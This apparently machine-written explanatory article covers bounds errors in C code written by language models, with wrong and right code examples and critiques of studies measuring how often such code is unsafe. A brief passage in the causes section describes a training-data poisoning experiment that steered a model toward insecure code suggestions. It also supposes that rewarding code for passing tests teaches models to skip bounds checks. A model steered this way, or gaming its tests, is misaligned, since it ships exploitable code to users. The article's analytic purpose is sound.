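# Memory safety in C code written by language models: bounds errors, length-carrying buffers and sanitizer testing

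## How C programs overrun memory

Much of the software that other software depends on is still written in C or its descendant C++, including operating systems, browsers, network services, media libraries and document parsers (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *REVELIO*). C gives a program direct access to memory and checks almost nothing about what the program does there. A C program can therefore read or write past the end of the block of memory it was meant to use and carry on running. Programmers call this a bounds error. Bounds errors have opened security holes for decades, and language models, which now write a great deal of C, make them too.

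"Memory safety" usually means freedom from bounds errors and a few related faults. Practitioners probably disagree about which faults the term covers, according to *CWE-119*, an entry in the nonprofit MITRE's public catalog of software weaknesses.

### Addresses, buffers and pointers

A computer's memory is a long row of bytes, each with a numbered address. A buffer is a fixed-size block of these bytes that holds a run of values. The declaration `char name[16];` reserves a buffer of sixteen bytes, enough for sixteen plain characters, which the program reaches as `name[0]` to `name[15]`. `name[16]` is the first byte past the end. Compilers, the programs that translate C into machine instructions, often warn about a constant index like that one. They usually don't warn about `name[i]`, because `i` gets its value only when the program runs, and standard C does not compare that value with 16.

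A pointer is a variable that holds an address, and an ordinary, or raw, pointer holds nothing else. Na (2023) says in *-fbounds-safety*, a talk about Apple's bounds-checking extension to C, that "C pointers do not have bounds information". If `p` points to an integer, then `p + i` is the address `i` integers further along, so on a machine with 4-byte integers `p + 3` is 12 bytes past `p`. The expression `p[3]` is shorthand for the value at that address. C permits this arithmetic whether `p` points into an array of a thousand integers or at a single integer with unrelated data beside it. Na, Cloutier, Stefanski and colleagues observe in their proposal *RFC: Enforcing Bounds Safety in C* that many pointers in real programs point to a single object. Moving such a pointer one step in either direction takes it out of bounds.

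When a C program passes an array to a function, the function receives a pointer without the array's size. Even if the parameter is declared as `char buf[16]`, the compiler treats it as `char *buf` and ignores the 16. If the caller passes a 16-byte array called `name`, `sizeof name` gives 16 in the caller, but `sizeof buf` inside the function gives 8 on a typical 64-bit machine, which is the size of a pointer.

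### Where the length goes

Because the pointer cannot carry the length, the function has to get the length some other way. Usually it comes as an extra parameter, as in `void fill(int *buf, size_t count)`, or as a neighboring field when the pointer is inside a larger record. Nothing in the language connects `count` with `buf`, so a caller may pass the wrong number, and a function that receives the right one may still misuse it. In Na's example, a loop runs while `i <= count` instead of `i < count`, so it writes eleven integers when `count` is 10.

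The convention gives little help with, for example, the standard copying function `memcpy(dst, src, n)`, which copies `n` bytes from `src` to `dst`. The function takes two pointers but only one number, `n`, which must not exceed the size of either buffer.

C marks the end of a string with a zero byte, so "hello" takes six bytes, and code finds a string's length by scanning for the zero. The function `strcpy` copies everything up to and including the zero without checking the size of the destination. One of the faulty programs in MITRE's *CWE-787* looks up the host name for an internet address and copies it with `strcpy` into a 64-byte buffer. Anyone who controls the host name can make it long enough to overrun the buffer.

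Buffers whose size depends on the input usually come from `malloc`. The program requests a number of bytes and gets back the address of the first one, or a null pointer (a pointer to nothing) if the request fails. Standard C offers no way to recover the requested size from the pointer later. The request can also be too small, because of a miscount or because the multiplication that produced it overflowed. MITRE describes a program that allocates room for exactly as many pointers as the user requested and then writes one more, a null pointer, to mark the end of the list.

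### Undefined behavior

Languages such as Java check every array index against the array's length at runtime and stop the operation with an error if the index is out of range. The C standard does not define what happens when a program accesses memory outside a buffer. This is called undefined behavior, and the compiler may generate code that assumes the access never happens. Computing an address well outside a buffer is also undefined, even if the program never uses the address.

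A bounds error may crash the program, produce a wrong value, or have no visible effect. Errors with no visible effect are the most troublesome. If a few unused bytes happen to follow a 16-byte buffer, a program that writes a seventeenth byte can pass every test on its developer's machine, then corrupt a live variable when a newer compiler arranges memory differently. Undefined behavior can also disable a bounds check. A programmer might test whether `p + n < p` to catch an address that has wrapped around the top of memory. Since a valid `p + n` is never less than `p` when `n` is zero or more, the compiler may treat the test as always false and delete it.

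### The name reader

All of this fits in a three-line function. A program receives a packet (a short block of bytes from a network) that contains somebody's name. The first byte is the name's length in bytes, `n`, and the name follows. The function copies the name into a 16-byte buffer and writes a zero after it, so the rest of the program can treat it as a string.

```c
void read_name(char *out, const unsigned char *packet)
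{
    size_t n = packet[0];
    memcpy(out, packet + 1, n);
    out[n] = '\0';
}
```

This works when the packet's first byte gives the true length of the name. If a 4-byte packet arrives with a first byte of 200, only three bytes of name follow, but the function still copies 200. It therefore reads 197 bytes past the end of the packet, copying whatever the program happened to keep there. It writes those 200 bytes and a terminating zero into a 16-byte buffer, so the last 185 of the 201 bytes land outside it.

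For a packet of `len` bytes, where `len` is at least 1, the copy reads `n - (len - 1)` bytes too many if that number is positive. The function writes `n - 15` bytes too many if that number is positive. Either overrun can occur without the other.

| Packet length | `n` | Bytes read past the packet | Bytes written past the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| 17 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
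| 4 | 200 | 197 | 185 |

The third row is the easiest to miss in review because sixteen characters fit into sixteen bytes and only the terminating zero falls outside. `n` comes from a single byte, so it can reach 255, and the overrun can reach 240 bytes.

The function is safe when the packet has at least 1 byte, `n` is at most the packet's length minus 1, and `n` is at most 15. The code has to check the first condition before the other two, because an empty packet has no `n` to read. C programs also usually store lengths as unsigned numbers, so an empty packet's length minus 1 would wrap around to a huge value, and any `n` would pass the second check.

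With this signature, though, the function cannot test them, because it receives only two addresses. A programmer could add a line that rejects any `n` above 15, but that would help only if every caller supplies a buffer of at least 16 bytes, which the function cannot check. The function cannot even guess the packet's length, since a 4-byte packet and a 400-byte packet look the same from inside it, and the limit of 15 still allows the 12-byte over-read in the table's second row. Fixing the function requires changing what callers pass to it.

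This kind of fault also occurs in real software. MITRE's *CWE-125* includes a teaching example with nearly the same fault, in which a program copies a message from a network connection and uses the length written inside the message to decide when to stop. MITRE also lists Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the encryption library OpenSSL. That code also relied on a length that did not match the data, and it returned memory that could include private cryptographic keys.

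### Bounds errors, lifetime errors and their numbers

A bounds error, also called a spatial memory error, occurs when a program uses an address outside a buffer. A lifetime error, or temporal memory error, occurs when a program misuses memory it has already released. A program releases memory from `malloc` by calling `free`, after which `malloc` may give the same bytes to another part of the program. If the first part then uses its old pointer, it can read or change the other part's data. MITRE calls this "use after free". Releasing the same memory twice is also a lifetime error.

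Bounds errors and use-after-free errors need different fixes. Suppose the caller of the name reader gets its 16 bytes from `malloc`, frees them, and then prints the name. Every index is between 0 and 15, so even a perfect bounds check would not detect the error. Na's talk lists five properties that C does not guarantee: bounds safety, lifetime safety, type safety, initialization before use, and thread safety. Na says that Apple's extension provides only bounds safety.

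Studies of C code usually identify faults by their numbers in MITRE's catalog, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Version 5.0, from October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The table below lists the ten that matter most for C memory errors. The ranks come from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) and, for places 26 to 40, from MITRE's *2025 "On the Cusp"* list. The last column counts the vulnerabilities of each type in that year's data that attackers are known to have exploited.

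| CWE | What it covers | 2025 rank | Known exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | Any access outside a buffer; the parent of 787 and 125 | 39 | 1 |
| 787 | Write outside a buffer | 5 | 12 |
| 120 | Copying input without checking that it fits; a kind of 787 | 11 | 0 |
| 121 | Overflow of a buffer on the stack; a kind of 787 | 14 | 4 |
| 122 | Overflow of a buffer on the heap; a kind of 787 | 16 | 6 |
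| 125 | Read outside a buffer | 8 | 3 |
| 131 | Wrong calculation of a buffer's size; can lead to 787 or 125 | not in first 40 | not listed |
| 190 | Integer overflow; can lead to 131 | 30 | 2 |
| 476 | Use of a null pointer | 13 | 0 |
| 416 | Use after free, a lifetime error | 7 | 14 |

A running function keeps its local variables on the stack, while `malloc` allocates memory from the heap. If the caller declares `char name[16];` as a local variable, the name reader's out-of-bounds write is a CWE-121, and therefore also a CWE-787 and a CWE-119. Its out-of-bounds read is a CWE-125.

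That nesting makes the ranks hard to interpret. MITRE scores each weakness by how many published vulnerabilities belong to it and their average severity, using 39,080 records in the 2025 edition. Until 2024 it folded the narrow entries into broader ones before counting. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) explains that the 2025 edition used the records as filed, so CWE-120, CWE-121 and CWE-122 entered the list for the first time while CWE-119 dropped from 20th to 39th. That drop is not evidence that buffer overruns have become less common. The same heap overflow may appear under CWE-122 in one record and CWE-787 in another, depending on who filed it. "Buffer overflow" is also a poor label in a study. MITRE advises against it because some people mean only writes past the end of a buffer and others mean any access outside it, including reads.

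### What an overrun gives an attacker

An out-of-bounds write changes data stored near the buffer, which might be a flag that records whether the user is an administrator or an address that tells the program which instructions to run next. An attacker who can choose that address may be able to run code of their choice. According to MITRE, control over a single byte can sometimes be enough. An out-of-bounds read changes nothing but can expose passwords, keys or personal data. It can also reveal where things are in memory, which weakens the defense of placing them at random addresses, so attackers sometimes pair a read error with a write error. Even a crude overrun can crash a service. According to the *Secure by Design Alert* issued by the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, intruders frequently use these flaws to get into an organization's network and then move further inside it.

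Real attacks support the concern, more strongly for writes than for reads. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) ranks the weaknesses behind 182 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. Command injection, which does not involve buffer errors, came first, followed by use after free. Out-of-bounds writes came third and heap overflows ninth. Out-of-bounds reads ranked eighth in the general list but missed this top ten. MITRE cautions that some kinds of attack are harder to detect than others, and reads that leave no trace may be among them. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that CISA found that a small group of avoidable errors, including memory-safety failures and injection, accounts for a disproportionate share of real exploitation.

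### How a language model comes to write C

A language model writes a function by extending a prompt one fragment at a time. The prompt might be a comment describing the name reader, followed by the function's first line. The result reflects the prompt and the large amount of code in the model's training data, including unsafe C. Generation alone does not compile or run the code. If the prompt contains the first line above, with its two raw pointers, the model cannot write a body that checks the packet's length, however careful the rest of the code is.

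A model can also work as an agent, using software that lets it open and edit a project's files, run tools such as a compiler or a test suite, and receive the output as further text. An agent can find which functions call the name reader, add the missing length to its parameters and correct the callers. It can also run the function before declaring it finished, but how useful that test is depends on the input. For example, a packet with the bytes 3, A, n, a passes through the unsafe version without a fault.

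## Bounds mistakes that language models make in C

Most bounds mistakes in model-written C, like those in the name reader, have no visible effect until an input is longer or larger than expected, but they still cause a large share of visible failures. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examines 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed in testing. Seven models wrote them in C, C++, Java and Rust to solve programming-contest problems. With the plain prompt, 2,955 of the C programs crashed, and 1,510 of those crashes (51.1 percent) came from an out-of-bounds access. That share is probably a little too high, because the model that classified the crashes tended to choose "out of bounds" whenever the system reported only a segmentation fault, the generic error for accessing forbidden memory. The overall trends were the same after correcting for the classifier's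 known errors.

Most of the seven models date from 2024, so the counts are partly out of date. Code from the newest, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, crashed much less often. The paper breaks crashes down by model only for Java, where gpt-oss-120b's code had 132 crashes and each of the other models' had between 345 and 924. But 55 of the 132 were out-of-bounds accesses, about the same proportion as for the older models.

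In the literature review *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2024, updated 2026), 10 of the 21 studies that named specific weaknesses in model-written code reported memory faults. Six studies reported out-of-bounds writes, six reported integer overflow and five reported null-pointer use. The review attributes the overflows mostly to missing input checks.

### Input and copying without a limit

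The simplest mistake is to read text into a buffer without giving its size.

```c
char name[16];
scanf("%s", name);     /* wrong: no limit */
scanf("%15s", name);   /* right: 15 characters and the zero */
```

With the format `%s`, `scanf` stores characters until it meets a space or a line break. If somebody types 100 letters into a 16-byte buffer, it writes 101 bytes, including the terminating zero, and 85 of them land past the end. The correct width is 15 because `scanf` does not count the terminating zero. `fgets` does count it, so `fgets(name, sizeof name, stdin)` correctly uses the full size.

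A program can limit its input and still overrun a buffer one line later. Lee, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Human vs AI*, print part of a file-copying program by GPT-5. It reads the new file's name with `fgets`, which respects the size of `buffer`, and then runs `strcpy(destination_file_name, buffer)`. The copy is safe only if the destination is at least as large as the longest string `buffer` can hold, and nothing in that line ensures it. A limited copy looks like this:

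```c
strcpy(dest, buffer);                               /* wrong */

int r = snprintf(dest, sizeof dest, "%s", buffer);  /* right */
if (r < 0 || (size_t)r >= sizeof dest) return -1;
```

`snprintf` writes no more bytes than its second argument allows, including the terminating zero, and returns the length the whole string would have needed. The second line uses that length to reject a name that did not fit. This works only if `dest` is an array declared in the same function, not a pointer.

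`strcat` appends one string to another, so the space already in use counts too.

```c
char path[32] = "/tmp/";
strcat(path, name);                                 /* wrong */

char path[32];
int r = snprintf(path, sizeof path, "/tmp/%s", name);  /* right */
if (r < 0 || (size_t)r >= sizeof path) return -1;
```

The prefix takes 5 bytes and the terminating zero takes 1, which leaves 26 for the name, so a 27-character name overruns a buffer that looks large enough.

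### Missing capacities and miscounted ends

Sometimes the mistake is already in the function's first line, as it is in the name reader.

```c
void read_name(char *out, const unsigned char *packet);       /* wrong */
int  read_name(char *out, size_t cap,
               const unsigned char *packet, size_t len);      /* right */
```

`cap` is the number of bytes available at `out`, and the `int` result lets the function report failure. Keeping the old signature and using `sizeof out` as the limit is a tempting but incorrect repair, because `out` is a pointer and its size on a 64-bit machine is always 8 bytes. The function would then truncate names that fit in a 16-byte buffer and could still overrun a 4-byte one.

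Given the capacity, a model can still compare it wrongly.

```c
if (n > cap) return -1;    /* wrong: accepts n == cap */
if (n >= cap) return -1;   /* right: keeps a byte for the zero */
memcpy(out, packet + 1, n);
out[n] = '\0';
```

With `cap` and `n` both 16, the wrong test lets the code write the terminating zero to `out[16]`. The same miscount occurs in allocation, where `malloc(strlen(s))` leaves no room for the zero and should be `malloc(strlen(s) + 1)`.

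Programs also run off the front of an array. Nogueira and colleagues show a Java program that fills a table from earlier entries. In C the loop would look like this:

```c
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)              /* wrong: starts at 1 */
    dp[i] = dp[i - 1] + dp[i - 2];

for (int i = 2; i < n; i++)              /* right */
    dp[i] = dp[i - 1] + dp[i - 2];
```

When `i` is 1, the wrong version reads `dp[-1]`. Java stops with an error, but C would normally read whatever integer lies before the array and add it to the result.

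### Output that outgrows its input

Some functions write more bytes than they read. A program that prepares text for a web page, for example, has to replace every `&` with the five characters `&amp;`.

```c
char *d = out;             /* out has strlen(s) + 1 bytes */
for (; *s; s++) {
    if (*s == '&') { memcpy(d, "&amp;", 5); d += 5; }
    else           { *d++ = *s; }
}
*d = '\0';
```

The pointer `d` moves forward with each write. For "hello" the buffer is exactly big enough. For "&&&" it has 4 bytes and the loop writes 16. The correct version keeps a second pointer, `end = out + cap`, and checks the remaining space at the top of the loop:

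```c
size_t need = (*s == '&') ? 5 : 1;
if (need >= (size_t)(end - d)) return -1;
```

The comparison is `>=` so that one byte always remains for the terminating zero. The undersized buffer is hard to spot in review because `strlen(s) + 1` is the usual size for a copy and the loop does the replacement correctly. A reviewer has to read the two together to notice that the text can grow fivefold.

### Lengths that change sign or wrap around

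`memcpy` takes its length as a `size_t`, an unsigned integer type that can't hold negative numbers. If a program passes a negative signed integer as the length, C silently converts it to an unsigned one.

```c
int len = read_length(packet);            /* suppose this gives -1 */
if (len > 15) return -1;                  /* wrong: -1 passes */
if (len < 0 || len > 15) return -1;       /* right */
memcpy(out, packet + 4, len);
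```

The wrong test accepts -1 because it is not greater than 15. On a 64-bit machine, the conversion then turns -1 into 2^64 - 1, about 18 quintillion bytes, and the program will likely crash.

The operating-system function `read` sets a similar trap. It returns the number of bytes that it read, or -1 if it failed.

```c
ssize_t n = read(fd, buf, sizeof buf);        /* wrong */
buf[n] = '\0';

ssize_t n = read(fd, buf, sizeof buf - 1);    /* right */
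if (n < 0) return -1;
buf[n] = '\0';
```

With a 16-byte buffer, the wrong version writes the zero to `buf[-1]` after a failed read and to `buf[16]` after a full read, both outside the buffer.

The problem with unsigned numbers is that they wrap. A 32-bit unsigned sum keeps only the remainder after division by 2^32, so a large enough total comes out small. Suppose a file format gives a field's offset `off` and its length `n` in bytes, the file is `len` bytes long, and all three are 32-bit unsigned numbers.

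```c
if (off + n > len) return -1;                 /* wrong */
if (off > len || n > len - off) return -1;    /* right */
```

If `len` is 64, `off` is 8 and `n` is 4,294,967,292, the true value of `off + n` is 4,294,967,300, or 2^32 + 4, which wraps to 4 in 32 bits. Since 4 is not greater than 64, the check `off + n > len` doesn't reject the input, and the program goes on to read about 4 gigabytes from a 64-byte file. The correct check, `off > len || n > len - off`, subtracts instead. Its first half rejects any `off` greater than `len`, so the subtraction in the second half can't wrap. Without the first half, an `off` of 65 would make `len - off` wrap to 4,294,967,295, and every `n` would pass. A 64-bit processor doesn't prevent the original error by itself, because C still adds two 32-bit unsigned numbers in 32 bits there.

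### Allocations that come out too small, or fail

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, gave seven models prompts such as a request for a C function that reads `n` integers and returns them in a newly allocated array. All seven produced versions of this line, and none of them consistently added the guard that the researchers wanted:

```c
int *a = malloc(n * sizeof(int));                 /* wrong */

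if (n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int)) return NULL;      /* right */
int *a = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
if (a == NULL) return NULL;
```

The multiplication in this line can also wrap. The researchers passed the line to Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a formula, and it found `n` = 2^30 + 1, or 1,073,741,825. With 4-byte integers, the array needs 4 × (2^30 + 1) = 2^32 + 4 bytes. If `size_t` has 32 bits, the product wraps to 4, `malloc` reserves room for only one integer, and the program writes out of bounds starting with the second.

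If `size_t` has 64 bits, as on an ordinary laptop or server, the multiplication does not wrap. The program asks for 4,294,967,300 bytes and gets either a buffer of the right size or a null pointer. With 4-byte elements, a 64-bit product starts to wrap only at `n` = 2^62, more elements than any real machine could hold. Blain and Noiseux told the solver to treat `n` and the product as 32-bit numbers, so their proofs describe small 32-bit processors and do not carry over to most desktop programs. Their finding that 67 percent of answers to memory prompts were vulnerable should be read with that assumption in mind. A 64-bit program can still have the problem if it stores the size in a 32-bit variable. For the same `n`, `uint32_t size = n * sizeof(int);` sets `size` to 4 on any machine.

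The guard in the correct version divides the largest `size_t` value by the element size, and that division can't wrap. C programmers often call `calloc(n, sizeof(int))` instead. It takes the two factors separately, and current C libraries return a null pointer if their product doesn't fit in a `size_t`.

The last line of the correct version handles that null pointer. Without that line, a failed allocation leaves `a` equal to zero, and `a[0] = 1` usually crashes the program. A larger index can do more harm because `a[i]` refers to address `4 * i`, which may be real memory. On some small processors even address zero is real memory, and the write may go unnoticed.

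### Risky functions in human and model code

People write these lines too, so the question is whether models write them more often. Lee and colleagues compared human and model answers to 113 C programming questions from the forum Stack Overflow, all posted after the models' training data ended. The human sample was the first version of each accepted answer. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered every question three times. The researchers counted calls to "security-sensitive functions", standard C functions that are dangerous when used carelessly. These included `strcpy`, `memcpy`, `scanf`, `read` and `malloc`, along with functions whose risks have nothing to do with bounds, such as `system`. Three static analyzers, tools that search source code for defects without running it, flagged the calls that looked unsafe.

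| Author | Programs | Calls per program | Calls per 100 lines | Flagged calls | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow users | 113 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 31 of 57 | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 339 | 2.71 | 3.1 | 316 of 917 | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 339 | 2.39 | 2.5 | 338 of 811 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 339 | 1.92 | 2.7 | 288 of 651 | 44% |

The models called risky functions more often, but the analyzers flagged a smaller share of their calls. Lee and colleagues stress the higher number of calls because it gives deployed code more chances of a vulnerability. Most of the gap per program comes from length, though. The researchers asked the models for complete programs, while forum answers are often fragments, and the figures imply about 26 lines for a human answer and 70 to 95 for a model's. Multiplying the columns gives between 1.0 and 1.2 flagged calls per 100 lines for all four sources,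 so they hardly differ on that measure. The human sample contains only 57 calls, and a flag marks a suspected fault, not a confirmed one.

The researchers also gave GPT-5 its programs back with a warning about the specific function at issue. The number of programs flagged for `gets`, which reads a line with no limit on its length, fell from 3 to 0, and the number flagged for `strcpy` fell from 9 to 2. The drop was smaller for `memcpy`, from 37 to 26, and for `read`, from 13 to 12. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of repair needed. The model can replace `gets` and `strcpy` with safer functions, but `memcpy` and `read` already take a length, which the model must get right. The tools may also explain part of the difference, because Flawfinder, one of the three, works largely by matching function names and can flag a `read` call whose size is correct.

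### Message parsers for embedded devices

Forum questions and contest problems seldom involve the kind of C that runs inside a car or a medical device. Dunne (2026) studied model-written networking code for such devices in a University of Waterloo doctoral thesis, *Mitigating Risks to Dependability from Vibe-Coding C for Embedded Systems*. The typical function in this code is a larger version of the name reader. It parses a message field by field and may or may not trust the lengths given in the message. Developers have a good reason to give this work to a model, because network standards are public and precise enough to paste into a prompt, according to a University of Waterloo seminar notice.

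The work began with fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to make it fail. According to a separate study, *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* (2025), Dunne and the thesis supervisor, Sebastian Fischmeister, found weak boundary checks and poor pointer management, especially in the functions that parse messages. Dunne later added static analysis, focusing particularly on memory management.

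Dunne concludes that models do poorly on tasks that involve direct interaction with memory, and that scores on existing C benchmarks do not show this because their problems are too far from real C programming. The thesis introduces EmbedEvalC, a public set of C coding challenges modeled on real embedded tasks. *RealEmbedBench* (2026) makes a similar criticism of general coding benchmarks, but its tasks instead test working within an existing embedded project, implementing state machines and moving code between operating systems. A high score on those tasks may therefore reveal little about a model's bounds checks.

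### Why models write them

Researchers have directly tested only one of the usual explanations for these mistakes, the wording of the prompt. Unsafe training code, tests that use only ordinary inputs, and weak reasoning about distant parts of a program remain conjectures, although some data are relevant to each.

The most popular explanation is that models learn these mistakes from their training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) states without qualification that a model trained on public code reproduces that code's insecurity. It cites a study in which nine models made broadly the same errors across about 331,000 C programs. Blain and Noiseux suggest the same cause for the unguarded `malloc`, since most C code on the internet omits the guard. Shared errors would be expected if the models had learned from shared code, but also if the errors were simply easy to make. The best causal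 evidence comes from attacks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an experiment in which a handful of crafted files in a model's training data steered it toward insecure suggestions. Training code can therefore produce unsafe output, but the experiment did not measure how much ordinary careless C contributes. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on code with guards and one on code without them.

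The evidence on prompts is stronger but more mixed. *The Language of Security* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which prompts that stated security requirements reduced the amount of insecure code. Lee and colleagues' results from giving GPT-5 function-specific warnings also suggest that such prompts help. In Blain and Noiseux's tests, a general instruction to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow helped much less. Across 50 prompts and five models, the share of vulnerable answers fell from 64.8 to 60.8 percent, and the allocation faults hardly changed.

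These studies don't quite test whether models overrun buffers because the prompt omits the buffers' sizes. Blain and Noiseux varied the advice in their prompts, as did Lee and colleagues, but neither team varied whether the prompt stated a capacity. In the name reader, an instruction to write secure code does not give the size of `out`, so the model must either guess a limit or change the signature.

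Tests with only ordinary inputs hide faults. Nogueira and colleagues found that integer overflow caused 2,508 crashes in Rust and 145 in C on the same contest problems. Rust's test builds stop when a number overflows, while C usually carries on with a wrong value. Successful compilation is no better a guide. In *The Reliability Gap*, Jarrin, Antonie and Chaturvedi (2026) examined 1,195 C programs by four open-weight models on pointers, dynamic memory and data structures. Most compiled, but many then leaked memory or hung.

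Tests that use only short inputs may also teach models to omit bounds checks. Developers often train models by rewarding code that passes tests. If every name in those tests has fewer than 16 letters, a function that reads names into a 16-byte buffer gets no more reward with a bounds check than without one. This is plausible, but demonstrating it would require training a model with hostile inputs among its tests and comparing its C with that of a model trained without them.

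Whether a copy is safe often depends on an allocation in another function or on a condition that only the caller can guarantee. Nogueira and colleagues found that out-of-bounds accesses made up 36.1 percent of crashes on the easiest problems and 48.3 percent on the hardest, across all four languages. They suggest that models find it harder to keep distant parts of a longer program consistent. Part of the rise, however, comes from a drop in crashes caused by misread input, from 25.8 to 10.9 percent of the total. They also report that, after the models received the test results, only about 4.5 percent of programs with an out-of-bounds crash passed every test, compared with 12.4 percent of programs that had lacked an import. This fits their explanation, since a missing import needs only one local edit. But a compiler message also identifies the missing import, whereas a segmentation fault in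 C gives almost no indication of where the mistake is.

Contest programs are short and self-contained, so they are a weak test of reasoning across a real project. The unguarded `malloc` doesn't fit this explanation well either, because the whole fault is in one line. Blain and Noiseux asked models to review the security of 89 faulty programs the models had written, about three quarters of them in C, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. The researchers infer that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to apply it while writing. That may be right, but all 89 programs were faulty, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 89.

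## How often model-written C is unsafe

Published estimates of how much model-written C and C++ is unsafe range from under 10 percent to more than 60 percent. Differences between models explain little of that range. In the two studies with the highest figures, the gap between the best and worst models was only 14 percentage points in one and 16 in the other. Most of the remaining variation comes from the tasks the researchers set, the tool they used to look for faults, and what they counted as a fault.

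Different tools give different results for the name reader. A static analyzer that searches for risky functions flags it for calling `memcpy`, and may well flag the repaired version, which checks both lengths, for the same reason. A sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler builds into the program, reports an overrun only if one happens while the program runs. It reports an error for a packet that begins with 200, but nothing for the packet 3, A, n, a. A model checker uses a solver to search for any input that breaks a rule, so it finds the 200 without a test. If it examines the function without its callers, it reports the fault even when every caller already rejects such packets.

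The measured rate also depends on the tasks. Researchers often write prompts that each invite a particular weakness, such as copying a name of unknown length into a fixed buffer. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting rate is not the share of unsafe code in ordinary use. A rate for model-written code alone also can't show whether a programmer would have done better on the same tasks.

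The percentage also depends on which programs are in the denominator. Programs that do not compile or have no test inputs can never trigger a sanitizer, so including them lowers the rate.

### Early results: Copilot and FormAI-v2

In a still widely cited 2021 study, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub's coding assistant Copilot 89 programming scenarios in C, Python and the hardware language Verilog, and judged about 40 percent of the 1,689 programs it wrote vulnerable. Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025), in *LLM-CSEC*, note that the scenarios drew on MITRE's 2021 list of the most dangerous weaknesses, and that Pearce's team checked the code by hand and with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer. The 40 percent therefore measures how often Copilot made a well-known mistake in scenarios that all left room for one.

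The largest count, *How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024), covers only C. It uses FormAI-v2, a collection of programs written by nine models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Pro 1.0. All nine are long out of date, so the rates are historical. Each prompt asked for a C program of at least 50 lines and combined one of 200 subjects, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "excited". The researchers kept the 331,000 programs that compiled, and 310,531 remained after they removed near-duplicates.

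Tihanyi and colleagues checked the programs with ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C and C++, which follows each loop only to a fixed depth. They increased the depth step by step until ESBMC found a fault, proved there was none, or had run for 500 seconds. It found a fault in 62.07 percent of the programs and proved 8.27 percent free of the faults it can detect. Another 26.99 percent ran out of time, and the rest produced errors in the checker.

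The researchers describe the 62 percent as a minimum because more time might expose faults in the undecided programs. That holds only if the reported faults are real, and the example that opens their paper raises a doubt. GPT-4 wrote a program that reads two integers and prints their sum, and ESBMC reported three faults in it. One is real, since the sum overflows if somebody enters 2,147,483,647 and 1. The other two are "buffer overflows" in calls like this one:

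```c
int number1;
scanf("%d", &number1);
```

`%d` stores one integer and `number1` has room for one, so no input can make this call write past the variable. A number too large for an `int` is undefined behavior here, but that is a different fault from an overrun.

"Buffer overflow on scanf" accounts for 214,255 of the 765,366 violations in FormAI-v2, or 28 percent, second to null pointers at 38 percent. Some of those calls surely use `%s` with no limit and are dangerous, but the category also includes calls like the one above, so it can't serve as a count of buffer overruns. The categories that plainly describe an out-of-bounds array access add up to about 9 percent of the violations.

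A model checker's settings also affect how many faults it finds. Tihanyi and colleagues ran 23 configurations of ESBMC on the same 1,000 programs, and the number found to have a fault ranged from 25 to 491. The configuration that found 25 timed out on 887. Timeouts can also make one model look better than another. GPT-4o-mini had one of the lower fault rates, 57 percent, but it also wrote the longest programs and had the most timeouts, 37 percent.

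### A 32-bit definition of "vulnerable"

Blain and Noiseux gave each of seven models 500 prompts, and their detector flagged 55.8 percent of the resulting 3,500 programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 48.4 percent, and GPT-4o the highest, at 62.4 percent. The flagged code included the unguarded `malloc` line, which they found in the output of all seven models.

The prompts came in five groups of 100. The rate of unsafe code was 87 percent for integer arithmetic, 67 for memory allocation, 56 for input handling, 44 for authentication and 25 for cryptography. The headline figure is the average of the five, and would have been 63.5 percent without the cryptography prompts. The last three groups cover topics such as database queries, password hashing and key generation, so only the first two are very relevant to memory safety in C.

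The detector first searches the source for suspicious patterns, then encodes some of them as formulas for the solver Z3. If Z3 finds values that satisfy the formula, Blain and Noiseux call the finding formally proven. They report 1,055 such findings, in a set of about 1,950 flagged programs. The other findings come from pattern matching alone.

For an allocation, Z3 checks whether some `n` makes `n × sizeof(T)` smaller than `n`, where `T` is the element type and both numbers have 32 bits. With 4-byte integers, such an `n` always exists, for example 2^30 + 1. The formula doesn't constrain `n`, so nothing else in the program affects the result. Z3 would give the same answer for a program that reads `n` from untrusted network input and for one whose caller never passes more than 100. The solver therefore proves only a fact about 32-bit multiplication, and the pattern match determines which programs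 that fact is applied to.

That overflow usually doesn't happen in a 64-bit program, as the previous section explained. Blain and Noiseux published their data, so somebody could rerun the formulas with 64-bit sizes to see how many of the 1,055 remain.

They also tried to confirm seven findings by running them, and report that six produced crashes under AddressSanitizer (ASan), the sanitizer for invalid memory accesses. But only three of the six in their results table are invalid memory accesses. Two are heap overflows, both from the prompt that asks for an array of `n` integers, and one is an out-of-bounds read. The other three are a cracked password hash, a database injection, and an impossibly large allocation that ASan refused.

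Whether the heap overflows occur depends on how the test program was built. GCC's `-m32` option, which compiles for a 32-bit machine, makes the product wrap, and so does a test harness that stores the size in a 32-bit variable. In a normal 64-bit build, the same `malloc` line with the solver's value of `n` does not cause a heap overflow.

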